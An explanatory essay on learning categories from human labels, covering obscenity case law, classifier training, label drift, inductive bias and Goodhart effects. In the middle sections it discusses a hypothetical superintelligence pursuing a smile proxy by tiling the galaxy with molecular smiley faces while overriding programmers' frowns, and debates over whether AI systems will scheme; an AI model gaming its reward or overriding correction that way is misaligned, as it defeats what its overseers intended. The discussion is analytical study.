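# Learning a Category from Human Judgements: Why Labels Drift and Classifiers Extend Them Wrongly

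## Teaching a category by example

People can often sort cases into a category that they cannot define. Justice Potter Stewart admitted as much in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964), where he wrote of hard-core pornography that he might never succeed in defining it, "But I know it when I see it". Machine learning relies on the same ability. Engineers who want a program to pick out spam or abusive messages rarely write a definition. They collect people's verdicts on thousands of examples and have the program find a rule that reproduces them. That rule can fail to match the category the engineers had in mind, sometimes because people change their standards and sometimes because the program meets cases that nobody labelled.

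### Judging without a definition

Nico Jacobellis managed a cinema in Cleveland Heights, Ohio. The state's courts had fined him $2,500 for showing a French film, *Les Amants*, whose last reel contains an explicit love scene. Since *Roth v. United States* (1957) the Supreme Court had held that the constitutional protection of free speech does not cover obscenity, so the case depended on whether the film was obscene. Justice Stewart thought that states could punish only hard-core pornography. He used the sentence beginning "I know it when I see it" to exclude this film, which he said "is not that", though people tend to quote the sentence as a test for identifying pornography. His opinion gave the public one negative example, which taught a cinema manager that *Les Amants* was safe to show but very little about any other film.

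Six justices voted to reverse the conviction, but no more than two of them signed the same opinion. Justice Brennan wanted a national standard of decency, while Chief Justice Warren, dissenting, wanted a local one and asked who could define hard-core pornography more clearly than obscenity. Justice Harlan, also dissenting, thought every test came down to how the material "happens to strike the minds of jurors or judges".

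The Supreme Court's record suggests that the meaning of obscenity was unclear, though some judges thought otherwise. A law-review note from the early 1970s, *Obscenity*, quotes Justice Musmanno of Pennsylvania telling a congressional hearing in 1959 that the word was no more indefinite than the word "cat". But in *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. City of Dallas* (1968), Justice Harlan counted 55 separate opinions in the thirteen obscenity cases since *Roth* that had produced signed opinions for a decision or judgment, with between two and six per case. He wrote that anyone who studied the outcomes would end in "utter bewilderment". He did not blame bad drafting, because he thought reasonable people ordinarily disagree about particular items under any wording. His count overstates the disagreement over verdicts, since justices who voted the same way often wrote separately to give different reasons.

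The U.S. Supreme Court made a practice of deciding obscenity cases without agreeing on the reasons. *Redrup v. New York* (1967) covered three disputes over paperbacks and magazines from New York, Kentucky and Arkansas. *Redrup v. New York (1967)*, an entry in Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia, describes four views of obscenity among the nine justices at the time. The Court's unsigned opinion set out the competing views and found that the lower courts' judgments failed under all of them, but didn't choose among them. Afterwards, the Court reversed convictions whenever at least five justices, each applying a personal test, found the material not obscene. In *Potomac News Co. v. United States* (1967), the majority's entire explanation is a citation of *Redrup*.

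Brennan, dissenting in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Paris Adult Theatre I v. Slaton* (1973), counted 31 cases that the Court had disposed of in this way, including *Redrup*'s own three. He complained that these decisions settled matters between the parties but offered everyone else "only the most obscure guidance". A bookseller in 1970 who wanted to know what he could stock had a list of items that had all been ruled "not obscene", with hardly any reasons given. He could work out some of what was safe to sell, but not where the limit was.

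On the same day as *Paris*, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. California* (1973) replaced this practice with a written test, the first that a majority had agreed on since 1957. States may regulate a work if it meets three conditions:

- the average person, applying "contemporary community standards", would find that the work as a whole appeals to prurient interest, meaning a shameful or morbid interest in sex;
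- it depicts, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that state law specifically defines;
- as a whole it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Chief Justice Burger added "a few plain examples" of what a state might list. A dealer whose stock showed none of the listed conduct was now safe from prosecution. For the rest, jurors still had to make the hard judgement, using their own sense of what their community would tolerate. Burger accepted that Maine need not agree with Las Vegas, and that two juries could differ over the same material. Brennan, in a dissent joined by Stewart and one other justice, thought that the meaning of phrases like "patent offensiveness" would still depend on who was applying them.

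### Fitting a rule to labels

Suppose a company wants to remove harmful posts from its discussion site, but the site has far too many posts for its staff to read. The company uses supervised learning, the branch of machine learning that fits a rule to examples people have already sorted. It hires people, called judges here, to mark each of 50,000 posts "harmful" or "not harmful". That verdict is the post's label.

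The company sets aside 5,000 of the labelled posts and gives the other 45,000 to a learning program. The program turns each post into a string of numbers and passes the numbers through a formula with many adjustable settings, which produces a score between 0 and 1. The settings are arbitrary at first, and so are the scores. The program compares each score with the label (1 for harmful, 0 for not), adjusts the settings to shrink the gap a little, and goes through the posts repeatedly until the gaps stop shrinking much. Nobody gives the program a definition of harm, so it adjusts the settings using only the gap between score and label. The result is a classifier, a trained model that assigns labels to new posts.

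A formula with enough settings can memorise 45,000 answers, so a good score on those posts proves little. The company therefore runs the classifier on the 5,000 held-out posts, which played no part in the fitting, and finds that its answer differs from the label on 250 of them, an error rate of 5%. If the held-out posts are a random sample, the sampling error is about 0.6 percentage points either way (twice the square root of 0.05 × 0.95 / 5,000), so the estimate is precise.

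The 5% error rate on the held-out posts is an estimate only for posts with the same range and mix as those from which the company took its examples. That range and mix is called the training distribution. Suppose 2% of the archive consists of posts in coded slang, which the classifier labels correctly only half the time, and it gets 96% of the rest right. Its overall accuracy is then 0.98 × 96% + 0.02 × 50%, or about 95%. If the slang later spreads to 40% of new posts, accuracy drops to 0.6 × 96% + 0.4 × 50%, or just under 78%, even though the classifier hasn't changed. The held-out score can't be used to estimate accuracy on kinds of posts that were absent from the archive, which engineers call out of distribution.

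The test has another limit, which more held-out labels would not fix. Those labels came from the same judges as the rest. If the judges regularly mark a nurse's blunt advice on safer injecting as harmful, a classifier that copies the mistake is scored as correct. The test measures agreement with the judges, not whether the judges identified what the company had in mind.

### From the concept to its use

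The intended concept is the category that the people who commission the labels, here the company, want the system to recognise. Four steps separate this concept from the removal of an actual post, and each can fail in its own way.

The judge has to apply a concept that the company may never have settled. The company may not have decided, for example, whom a post must harm to count as harmful. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a Long Island shopkeeper who had sold "girlie" magazines to a sixteen-year-old boy. The Court treated the magazines as not obscene for adults, and the shopkeeper did not dispute that they met New York's written definition of "harmful to minors". The same magazines therefore had two correct labels, depending on whether the reader was an adult or a minor. Judges who are asked only "is this post harmful?" will each imagine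 their own reader, and some will imagine a teenager.

Labels also depend on what the judge sees. *Obscenity* recounts how an English court in 1868 condemned a whole pamphlet, though it found about half of it unobjectionable, using a test of what might corrupt the most corruptible reader. The American court that cleared James Joyce's *Ulysses* in 1933 considered the whole book and its effect on an average person. A moderator who sees one post without its thread is working more like the court of 1868. A label therefore depends on the judge, the wording of the question, the information on the screen and the other items in the batch.

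The company then has to turn verdicts into a training set, and it loses information both when it chooses the posts and when it records the verdicts. If it draws the posts from those that users have reported, a friendly-sounding investment scam that nobody reports never gets a label. Many projects also ask three judges about each post and keep only the majority answer, so the file doesn't show whether the judges split two to one or all agreed, and it omits their reasons. The *Redrup* reversals omitted reasons in the same way. Five justices could reach "not obscene" by several routes, but the record that other courts had to learn from contained only the word "reversed".

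The learning program must then infer a rule from the training set, and many rules fit the same labels. If nearly every harmful post in the set contains an insult, the rule "contains an insult" will fit the set very well but miss a politely worded threat. Testing on held-out posts will not reveal the fault, because nearly all the harmful posts there contain insults too.

Last comes use. The company has to choose the score at which it removes a post, and a cut-off that made sense for sending posts to a human reviewer may be reckless for automatic deletion. The authors of harmful posts react, too. They reword a message until it gets through, and the ones that get through are by construction the ones that the classifier scores low, harmful or not. The general statement is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: a proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in for something that one cares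 about but cannot measure directly, tends to stop tracking its target once people use it to select or control. (The law has several variants, with different causes.)

Good work at later steps does not make up for errors in earlier ones, and can make the result worse. If the judges' labels are systematically wrong, a more powerful learning program will reproduce the error more exactly.

### Two things called drift

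Six months after launch, the company checks its classifier against a new batch of labels and finds that agreement has fallen from 95% to 85%. An engineer would say the system has drifted, but "drifted" can describe two different events.

Label drift is a change over time in the label that judges give to the same item. For example, judges might pass a post about a five-day fast in January but label the same post "harmful" in July. Psychologists have produced such shifts in the laboratory. Courts noticed the possibility long ago. *Obscenity* quotes a 1948 Ohio court that called obscenity an undefinable something in people's minds, and not "the same today that it was yesterday".

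Label drift isn't always a mistake. In *Jacobellis*, Brennan quoted Judge Learned Hand's 1913 proposal that "obscene" should mark whatever compromise between candour and shame the community had reached "here and now". Hand saw no objection to a word with "a varying meaning from time to time". In his view the intended concept changes, so a judge whose verdicts never changed would eventually get them wrong. The company has to decide whether "harmful" on a discussion site is such a word, and it cannot infer the answer from the labels.

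The posts may instead have changed while the judges' standards stayed the same. For example, users may have adopted new slang or started using a drug that did not exist in January. The judges would still label every old post as they did before, and the classifier still applies the rule it learned from those labels, but some of the new posts are of kinds that the labels never covered.

The fall from 95% to 85% looks the same in both events. To tell them apart, the company can slip a few hundred of January's posts, unmarked, into the July judges' ordinary work. If the labels come back unchanged, apart from the odd slip that any judge makes, the posts have moved. If they come back different in a consistent direction, the judges have. (Both can happen at once, and then the re-labelled posts show how much of the fall is due to the judges.)

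The cause of a falling score matters because the usual fix is to collect fresh labels and retrain. That makes sense when the cause is new slang. But if the judges' standards have changed, the training set then mixes labels made under two standards, and the classifier learns a compromise that no judge held. A company that retrains every month on only the newest labels may not see its score fall. Agreement can stay at 95% all year even though the company removes posts in December that it would have left up in January.

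## Why labelled examples do not settle new cases

Suppose the company that runs the discussion site has got rid of label drift, and its judges apply one standard all year without mistakes. Their labels still wouldn't determine how the classifier should treat a post unlike any they have labelled, because many different categories fit the same examples.

### Eight categories that fit five labels

If we describe each post by three yes/no features (whether it contains an insult, whether it contains a threat, and whether it names a person), there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of post. A category is a choice of which kinds to include, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible categories, most of which have no name or use.

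The judges label five of the eight kinds. They mark three as harmful: an insult to a named person, an insult with a threat to a named person, and an insult with a threat that names nobody. They mark posts with neither insult nor threat as not harmful, whether or not the post names someone. Each label rules out half of the categories still standing, so the count goes 256, 128, 64, 32, 16, 8. These are the eight survivors, with their verdicts on the three kinds of post that the judges never saw:

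| Category that fits all five labels | Insult alone, nobody named | Polite threat to a named person | Polite threat, nobody named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an insult | harmful | not | not |
| Contains an insult or a threat | harmful | harmful | harmful |
| Contains a threat, or insults a named person | not | harmful | harmful |
| Has at least two of the three features | not | harmful | not |
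| Contains an insult plus another feature | not | not | not |
| Contains an insult, or threatens a named person | harmful | harmful | not |
| Contains an insult, or a threat that names nobody | harmful | not | harmful |
| Contains an insult plus another feature, or a polite threat that names nobody | not | not | harmful |

Each column has four "harmful" and four "not". If every category counts equally, the company has learned nothing from the five labels about the other three kinds of post. A sixth label would settle only its own column, because the four remaining rows would still split two and two in each of the others. A million more labelled posts of the five familiar kinds would not rule out any rows.

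Nobody would weight all eight rows equally, since the last one is bizarre. A learning method's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one rule over others that fit the same examples. Without some such preference, a program could only memorise. But this preference, rather than the judges' labels, then determines how new cases are classified. Suppose a program can only express rules in which each feature is required, forbidden or ignored. There are 27 such rules, or 28 with the rule that nothing is harmful. The only one that fits the five labels is the familiar "contains an insult", which lets through every polite threat.

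With n yes/no features, there are 2ⁿ possible items and 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible categories, according to *superexponential conceptspace*, a glossary entry on the discussion forum LessWrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, worked through a case with forty features in *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* (2008). There are over a trillion possible items, and a learner open to every category would have to see all of them. A learner restricted to rules that require, forbid or ignore each feature could find the right rule with about 64 examples, if that rule was among the candidates and each example eliminated half of those remaining. The restriction rules out far more categories than the examples do, and Yudkowsky concluded that learning "is nearly all inductive bias".

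### Green and grue

Preferring the simplest category does little on its own to settle new cases, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in 1955. Call a thing "grue" if someone examines it before 1 January 2030 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Nothing has to change colour to be grue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. Scorzato (2025) points out in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* that the data support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well as long as the date lies in the future. But the first new emerald that anyone digs up in 2030 would be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second.

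Grue seems contrived because its definition mentions a date. Goodman replied that this depends on the language one starts with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2030, and bleen if not", and would find our hypothesis the complicated one. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) sets out this reply but argues that people who define their basic concepts "against the grain of the world" should expect clumsy descriptions and wrong predictions. That seems right for emeralds, because anyone can wait until 2030 and look. It helps less with "harmful". However long the company waits, inspecting a polite threat will not show whether it belongs in the category, so somebody has to say what the category was meant to cover.

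In practice, machine learning does rely on simplicity. *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* (2019) calls Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest explanation compatible with experience, the cornerstone assumption of learning theory. It also gives an example in which the principle leads to a wrong conclusion. If an employer has rarely hired women, the simplest rule that fits its records is that women perform worse.

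A network can also learn categories that people have no word for. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), green things seem alike to us because recognising them was useful to our ancestors. Deep networks, the many-layered formulas behind most modern classifiers, don't share that history, and some of the features they detect make no sense to humans. The paper raises the possibility that these features help explain why networks predict protein folding better than people do. If so, a category that seems strange to us may reflect a real pattern, but it can still be the wrong one for a company that wanted the human category.

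### Smiles, happiness and molecular smiley faces

The best-known argument on this question began with a proposal to use examples instead of rules. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Bill Hibbard (2001) wanted to ensure that machines far cleverer than humans would treat people well. He rejected written laws like Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics because he thought laws are always ambiguous and need judges to apply them, and he disliked the idea of "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He proposed that relatively simple machines first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more powerful machines, so that human happiness reinforced their behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it. Hibbard saw some of the dangers. A machine that maximised average happiness might gain from the deaths of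 unhappy people, so he wanted it to value each person separately, as a mother values each of her children.

Yudkowsky objected on a mailing list in May 2003 that vast numbers of tiny machine-made mannequins would also satisfy such a recogniser, and that the plan would seem to work until the machine had the power to make them. Hibbard (2003) replied that a machine chasing such an immediate signal would not count as intelligent. A baby, he wrote, at first loves its mother for warmth, milk and smiles, and then builds a much richer picture of her on that basis. He argued that an intelligent machine would likewise come to connect happiness with family life, food, freedom and worthwhile work. He added that he himself was moved by the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, and that nothing in his model of the world gave him reason to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

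By 2006 the example had changed from mannequins to smiley faces. In a draft book chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence built to Hibbard's plan would tile the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". Hibbard (2006) replied by email that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, they will also be able to build a recogniser of human expressions that is more accurate than any person and "will certainly not be fooled". On his web page *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he objected that Yudkowsky was assuming a machine intelligent enough to control a galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human face.

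Yudkowsky accepted that the machine could tell the two pictures apart. In his email of 12 June 2006, he distinguished this from classifying them. A machine can tell pictures apart by comparing their pixels, but to classify them it has to put both under "smile", or only one, and the pixels don't show which the programmers would want. He used the old, possibly invented, story of an army network that was meant to detect tanks but learned to detect cloudy weather. Someone who wanted a weather detector could have trained the network on exactly the same photographs, and would have called it stupid if it had learned to detect tanks.

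Hibbard also complained that he had already abandoned the idea Yudkowsky was attacking. In a 2004 paper he had replaced the hard-wired recogniser with one that keeps learning, guided by the agreement of the people it currently recognises as human. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, since tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" could stand in for the people. That seems too quick, because continuing correction would deal with many odd cases as they came up. But people would have to correct the machine before it acted on its mistake at scale. Yudkowsky's email of 6 June 2006 describes a machine that has already done so, where a vast number of smiley faces outweighs the programmers' frantic frowns.

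### Cases that the judges had never considered

Two years later, Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) generalised the dispute. It imagines a machine trained on three smiles as positive examples and a handful of frowns, cats, boats and cars as negative ones. After the machine becomes more capable, it encounters a fourth smile, some galaxies and two molecular smiley faces. Of these new cases, a category could include only the smile or also the smiley faces, and either would fit the training set. The machine's way of generalising determines which category it adopts, but the correct one depends on what the people who chose the examples wanted.

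In this example, those people know what they want. If you show Hibbard a molecular smiley face, he will say at once that it isn't a smile. He could have answered, but nobody asked him in time. The company's polite threats are the same sort of case, and a few more labels would settle them.

The essay also discusses a different kind of case, that of Terri Schiavo, a Florida woman with severe brain damage whose husband and parents fought for years in court over whether doctors should remove her feeding tube. Yudkowsky asks what a machine could learn about her from pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece. Even if it perfectly recovered the rule someone had used to sort those pictures, it could not tell whether ending Schiavo's life support was murder. Nobody in ancient Greece went on breathing on life support with a brain like hers, so whoever sorted the pictures never had to weigh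 the considerations her case raises. Those considerations did not affect any label, so no learning method, however good, can recover them from the labels.

This is a stronger claim than the one about smiley faces, where the judge has an answer that the machine lacks. In the Schiavo case, the judge has no answer yet either, and may have to work one out through argument.

In his essay "Verifiability" (1945), Friedrich Waismann called this feature of words open texture. He argued that no definition of a word for things in the world can cover every case that might turn up. He asked what we should say about an animal that looked and behaved like a cat but then grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after it had died. Our use of the word "cat" doesn't settle whether such a creature is one. Waismann distinguished this from the vagueness of a word like "heap", which is often unclear in ordinary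 use, whereas "cat" hardly ever is.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart adopted the idea in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Suppose a rule bans vehicles from a park. Its makers had cars and buses in mind, and had decided that peace and quiet mattered more than drivers' convenience. Then a child brings an electric toy car. Hart thought that lawmakers have two handicaps in such cases. They can't foresee every combination of circumstances, and so their aim is unsettled for the ones they did not imagine. The makers of the park rule never considered whether to give up a little quiet for a child's pleasure. Once the question comes up, somebody has to weigh the two interests and choose, and that choice makes the rule more definite.

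Suppose some of the company's users begin posting messages from software that imitates their dead relatives. The 50,000 labels do not settle whether these posts are harmful, because the company has never weighed comfort to the bereaved against the deception of everyone else. If it sends a thousand such posts to its judges, the new labels will record whatever the judges on shift happened to decide. Hibbard turned to examples because written laws need judges, but if Hart is right about rules, examples need them just as much.

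Yudkowsky's claim is limited to what a machine can infer from one particular set of labels. A machine that had also read how people argue about guardianship, medicine and killing might predict fairly well how they would argue about Schiavo. But predicting the argument would not give it a label for the case, because even Schiavo's family never agreed.

### What a category is for

Simplicity was supposed to help a learner choose among the categories that fit the labelled examples. Whether it does depends on what the category is for. Zack Davis's *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* (2021) is about this question.

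Davis begins with categories that people draw in order to predict. If someone picks a whole number from 1 to 8 at random and you have to guess it, the best guess is 4.5, with an average squared error of 5.25. Learning whether the number is odd or even reduces that average only to 5, but learning whether it is in the lower or upper half reduces it to 1.25. Either fact rules out half the numbers, but "lower half" groups numbers that are close together, so it is more useful for guessing size.

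For most things, what counts as "close" depends on the purpose of the comparison. Davis gives the example of poison. Cyanide and hemlock belong together because both kill people, but a mind that had studied chemistry and never encountered a human would have no reason to group them. The grouping is also specific to humans, since the theobromine in chocolate is harmless to people at ordinary doses but can kill a dog. The category's boundary is compact when substances are compared by their effects on human health, but irregular when they are compared by chemical structure. Davis makes the same point about smiles. A molecular smiley face and a human smile may be close for an image classifier's curve detector but not at all similar by the standards of human morality.

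"Prefer the simple category" is therefore good advice only for a learner that already represents what the category is meant to track. For a program that works only from pixels, the simple boundary may well include the smiley faces, but it excludes them once the program also represents, at least roughly, whether anyone is happy.

Davis distinguishes this from another way a category can serve a purpose. He imagines an engineer who programs the sorting machine at a factory that extracts metal from two kinds of object. The factory pays its supplier $2 for one kind and $1 for the other, based on the machine's reports, and the engineer secretly owns a share of the supplier. He slightly widens the boundary of the $2 kind. The new category serves his purpose well by giving the factory worse information, which is why Davis classes it as partly deceptive. Values can legitimately decide what a category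 should help people predict, but they can't justify moving its boundary because a particular label is profitable. A company that asked its judges to be lenient with posts by large advertisers would be doing the same thing as the engineer, and its classifier would learn the distorted boundary.

### What the count leaves out

About sixteen years after *Magical Categories* appeared, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that its reasoning had failed. In his view, the essay relies on the enormous number of categories that fit any training set, but that number is no guide to what a network will learn, because training doesn't pick a category at random. He thinks the same reasoning would prove that networks never learn anything. Elsewhere, he gives the example of a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible sums. Of all the functions that fit those 992 sums, the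 share that gets even half of the others right is too small for ordinary high-precision software to calculate, yet such networks do generalise to sums they haven't seen.

Turner was building on a draft of Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), which argues against a related inference, that future AI systems will probably scheme against people because most possible systems are schemers. A later post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, traces the problem to Bertrand's paradox, an old puzzle in geometry. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in that circle. If the chord joins two random points on the circumference, the probability is 1/3. If it is drawn at right angles to a radius, through a random point on that radius, the probability is 1/2. If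 its midpoint is a random point inside the circle, the probability is 1/4. The question has no answer until someone specifies how the chord is chosen. The even split in the table of eight categories likewise came from a choice to give each row equal weight.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured the bias of actual networks in a setting much like the table, but with seven yes/no features instead of three, which gives 128 possible items. They trained small networks on the labels of 64 items and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ categories fit the training labels, so a learner that picks one at random does no better than a coin toss on the other 64. The networks did far better when the true category was simple, meaning that a short description could reproduce its full list of 128 answers. The researchers then weakened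 the networks' preference for simple categories by changing the range of random settings from which training starts. These networks did much worse on simple categories, and all the networks did badly on very complex ones.

Two opposing effects explain this. The number of categories roughly doubles with each extra unit of complexity, so almost all of them are complex. But in a network with typical starting settings, the chance of producing any particular category roughly halves with each extra unit. The two effects cancel, which leaves simple categories with a decent share of the total. The bias towards simplicity has to be very strong for this to happen. In the weakened networks, the simplest categories were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one, but there were so many complex categories that together they were far more likely than the simple ones.

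The 64 test items came from the same small pool as the training items, so the result can't be used to predict performance on posts unlike the training data, such as those with new slang. Simplicity also depends on how a learner represents its cases, as Davis's poisons show, and nobody knows how to measure the complexity of "harmful".

Given Turner's objection, the count proves only that labels alone can't settle a new case. Estimating how likely a particular learner is to get the case wrong requires studying that learner. Yudkowsky treated inductive bias as nearly the whole of learning, but he expected it to match human intentions badly. On everyday categories, it has matched them much better than he led readers to expect. In his essay, he scoffs at the idea of getting a chess player by training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of moves. Strong chess programs now use neural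 networks to evaluate positions, usually alongside search.

### Recognising a category and being guided by it

Turner also put the smiley-face case to a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, and it answered correctly. This is a weak test, because people had been discussing molecular smiley faces online since 2006 and the model's training text probably included the answer. Still, models routinely handle odd cases that nobody has written about, so they must have learned something about what people mean by a smile. Hibbard predicted that good recognition would be available by the time anyone could build a superintelligence. His prediction has held up fairly well so far, since much of that recognition already exists.

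The usual reply is that a machine can recognise a category without being guided by it. Yudkowsky made this point in an email of 6 June 2006: "The AI *is* the code." The machine does not look over its code and hand it back if the code does the wrong thing. If engineers train a machine to produce whatever a smile recogniser scores highly, it may learn that they cared about happiness, but that knowledge will make no difference unless something in its training connects it to what the machine pursues. Yudkowsky argued to a commenter in 2008 that if a superintelligence would never confuse smiles with happiness, that counts against a plan to reward it with smiles, because it will go on pursuing the smiles.

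On this view, Turner's check can't show whether a model cares about people or only produces answers people rate highly, because either kind of model would say that tiling the galaxy with smiley faces is a bad idea.

The 2008 essay describes the "real problem" as one of communication, of "transmitting category boundaries" that no training data can fully delineate. Its defenders sometimes say its message was always that the machine will know what we want and won't care, but the text doesn't support that reading very well. If a model can learn category boundaries from text, then part of what the essay called the real problem has turned out to be easier than it suggested. Turner's opponents can fairly answer that Hibbard's plan needed the boundary inside the component that rewards the machine, and that a correct answer in conversation doesn't put it there.

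Turner and Hibbard make the stronger argument on whether machines can learn ordinary human categories well enough to apply them to strange cases. But Yudkowsky argues more convincingly that this is not sufficient, since being able to recognise happiness does not make a machine pursue it. Turner's objection also does not answer Yudkowsky's Schiavo case, because a better inductive bias can only recover an answer that somebody already had. Neither side has established how reliable a good recogniser remains when a machine uses it to choose among a very large number of possibilities, including ones that no person would have thought of.

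## What changes when a learned category is used to choose

A classifier can be right about nearly every post and still be wrong about the handful it scores highest. These errors hardly matter while the company only wants to sort its archive, but they matter a great deal once it acts only on the highest-scoring posts.

Suppose the company puts its harm classifier to two new uses. Each day it suspends the users who wrote the highest-scoring posts. It also sets up a program that answers newcomers' questions by drafting many replies and publishing the one with the lowest harm score. The classifier, labels and judges are the same as before, but the company measured its 5% error rate as an average over ordinary posts. That rate may not hold for either new use, because both select text with extreme scores.

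### Searching past the best answer

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the problem with a three-item example, adapted here to the company's reply program. Careful answers make up 49% of the drafts and have a true acceptability of 0.9. Vague answers make up another 49% and have a true acceptability of 0.6. The remaining 2% are soothing replies that contain bad advice, with a true acceptability of 0.4. The company's score weights true acceptability at 60% and soothing tone at 40%. For tone, the three kinds rate 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, so the overall scores are 0.62 for careful answers, 0.48 for vague ones and 0.64 for the soothing bad advice.

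Over ordinary drafts, the score has a correlation of about 0.88 with true acceptability, but the worst reply, the soothing one, scores highest. If the program publishes a single draft, the average acceptability is 0.74. If it writes five and publishes the top scorer, the average rises to 0.84, because the batch usually contains a careful answer and usually doesn't contain a soothing one. With a hundred drafts, at least one is a soothing reply 87% of the time, so the average drops to 0.47.

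The score and the mix of drafts stayed the same throughout, and the company only searched more drafts. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) reports an experiment with the same pattern, in which true performance peaked at around 512 candidates and collapsed by 2,048.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law is a loose name for several mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four of them. They write G for the goal, which here is how harmful a post really is, and M for the measure, which here is the classifier's score. (Take the score before the formula squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, so that it can be any number.)

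The mildest variant is regressional. Let M = G + N, where N is the classifier's error. Suppose that G and N are independent and that both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, centred on zero. If their variances are σG² and σN², the expected harm of a post with score m is

E[G | M = m] = m · σG² / (σG² + σN²).

With equal variances the fraction is one half, so a post that scores 3 has an expected harm of 1.5. This case doesn't need the formula, because harm and error have the same distribution and so each contributes half of any given score on average. The error averages zero over all posts but above zero among posts that scored 3, because a post is more likely to score that high if the error raised its score.

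If the company wants to suspend people whose posts have a harm above 2.5, but suspends them whenever the score is above 2.5, it will suspend too many. The ranking is still sound, because a higher score means a higher expected harm, so a company that has to pick ten posts should pick the top ten. This can hold even if the classifier's error depends on the harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) covers the case where the goal (here, harm) and the error are related, both are normal, and the goal has the larger variance. The average harm of the posts above a cut-off still grows roughly in proportion to the cut-off. With variances of 1 for harm and 0.5 for error, the proportion is 67% if the two are unrelated. It falls to 62% if the classifier tends to exaggerate serious harm (a covariance of 0.3), and rises to 78% if it tends to understate it (a covariance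 of −0.3).

Ranking posts by score works only if the error has the same spread for every kind of post. Suppose harm has a variance of 1. A post of a familiar kind, with an error variance of 0.25, scores 2. A post in new slang, with an error variance of 4, scores 3. The expected harm is 2 × 1/1.25 = 1.6 for the first and 3 × 1/5 = 0.6 for the second, so the company suspends the wrong author by choosing the higher score. Classifiers' errors tend to vary most on items unlike their training examples, which makes those items the most likely to get extreme scores.

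In extremal Goodhart, posts with extreme scores may belong to a different population from the posts on which anyone checked the score. Suppose the worst training posts contained four or five insults, more insults went with more harm, and the classifier learned to add a little to the score for each one. The highest-scoring post on the site is a list of sixty insults that a harassed member copied from her inbox to show the moderators. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two routes to such a failure. The classifier may have learned a simplified relationship that was good enough for ordinary posts, or it may have learned the right relationship for ordinary posts while a different one holds for extreme posts. They compare the second to a gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can handle. The list of insults looks like the second kind, because people who write a few insults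 are insulting somebody, but people who write very many are mostly quoting them.

The causal variant arises when the company changes posts instead of selecting them. It notices that posts with insults score high, so it installs a filter that replaces insults with asterisks. The average score halves, but every threat is still there. Insults and harm went together because hostile people tend to write both, so selecting posts without insults would have produced a less harmful batch. Replacing the insults does nothing about the hostile people. Manheim and Garrabrant's bluntest example is a teacher who improves a class's results by altering the marks.

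In the adversarial variant, other people exploit the classifier's errors for goals of their own. Some reword a message until it gets through, but people can also exploit posts that the classifier wrongly scores high. Suppose the classifier scores only posts that users report, and an employer wants discussion of a strike removed from the site. Its staff read thousands of posts about the strike and report only those that the classifier wrongly scores high. The company running the site then acts on the top-scoring posts and suspends strikers. Similarly, if the company pays members for each harmful post they find, some will open second accounts, write harmful posts and report them. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them.

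*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be of much use, and that the regressional kind doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second complaint is fair, because Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 about statistical regularities that "tend to collapse" when someone uses them for control. In the regressional case with normal errors nothing collapses, since each extra point of score adds as much expected harm at the top of the range as in the middle. The first complaint is also fair, because the strike-breaking employer relies on regressional error and the members with second accounts rely on a causal one. The adversarial label identifies who is responsible, while the other three describe how the score diverges from the goal.

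### Errors with heavy tails

The reassuring result about normal errors depends heavily on the shape of the normal distribution, under which errors ten times the typical size practically never happen. Many quantities have heavier tails, meaning that extreme values are rare but less rare than under a normal distribution. Under a power law, for instance, each doubling of the size divides the chance by the same factor, however large the size is.

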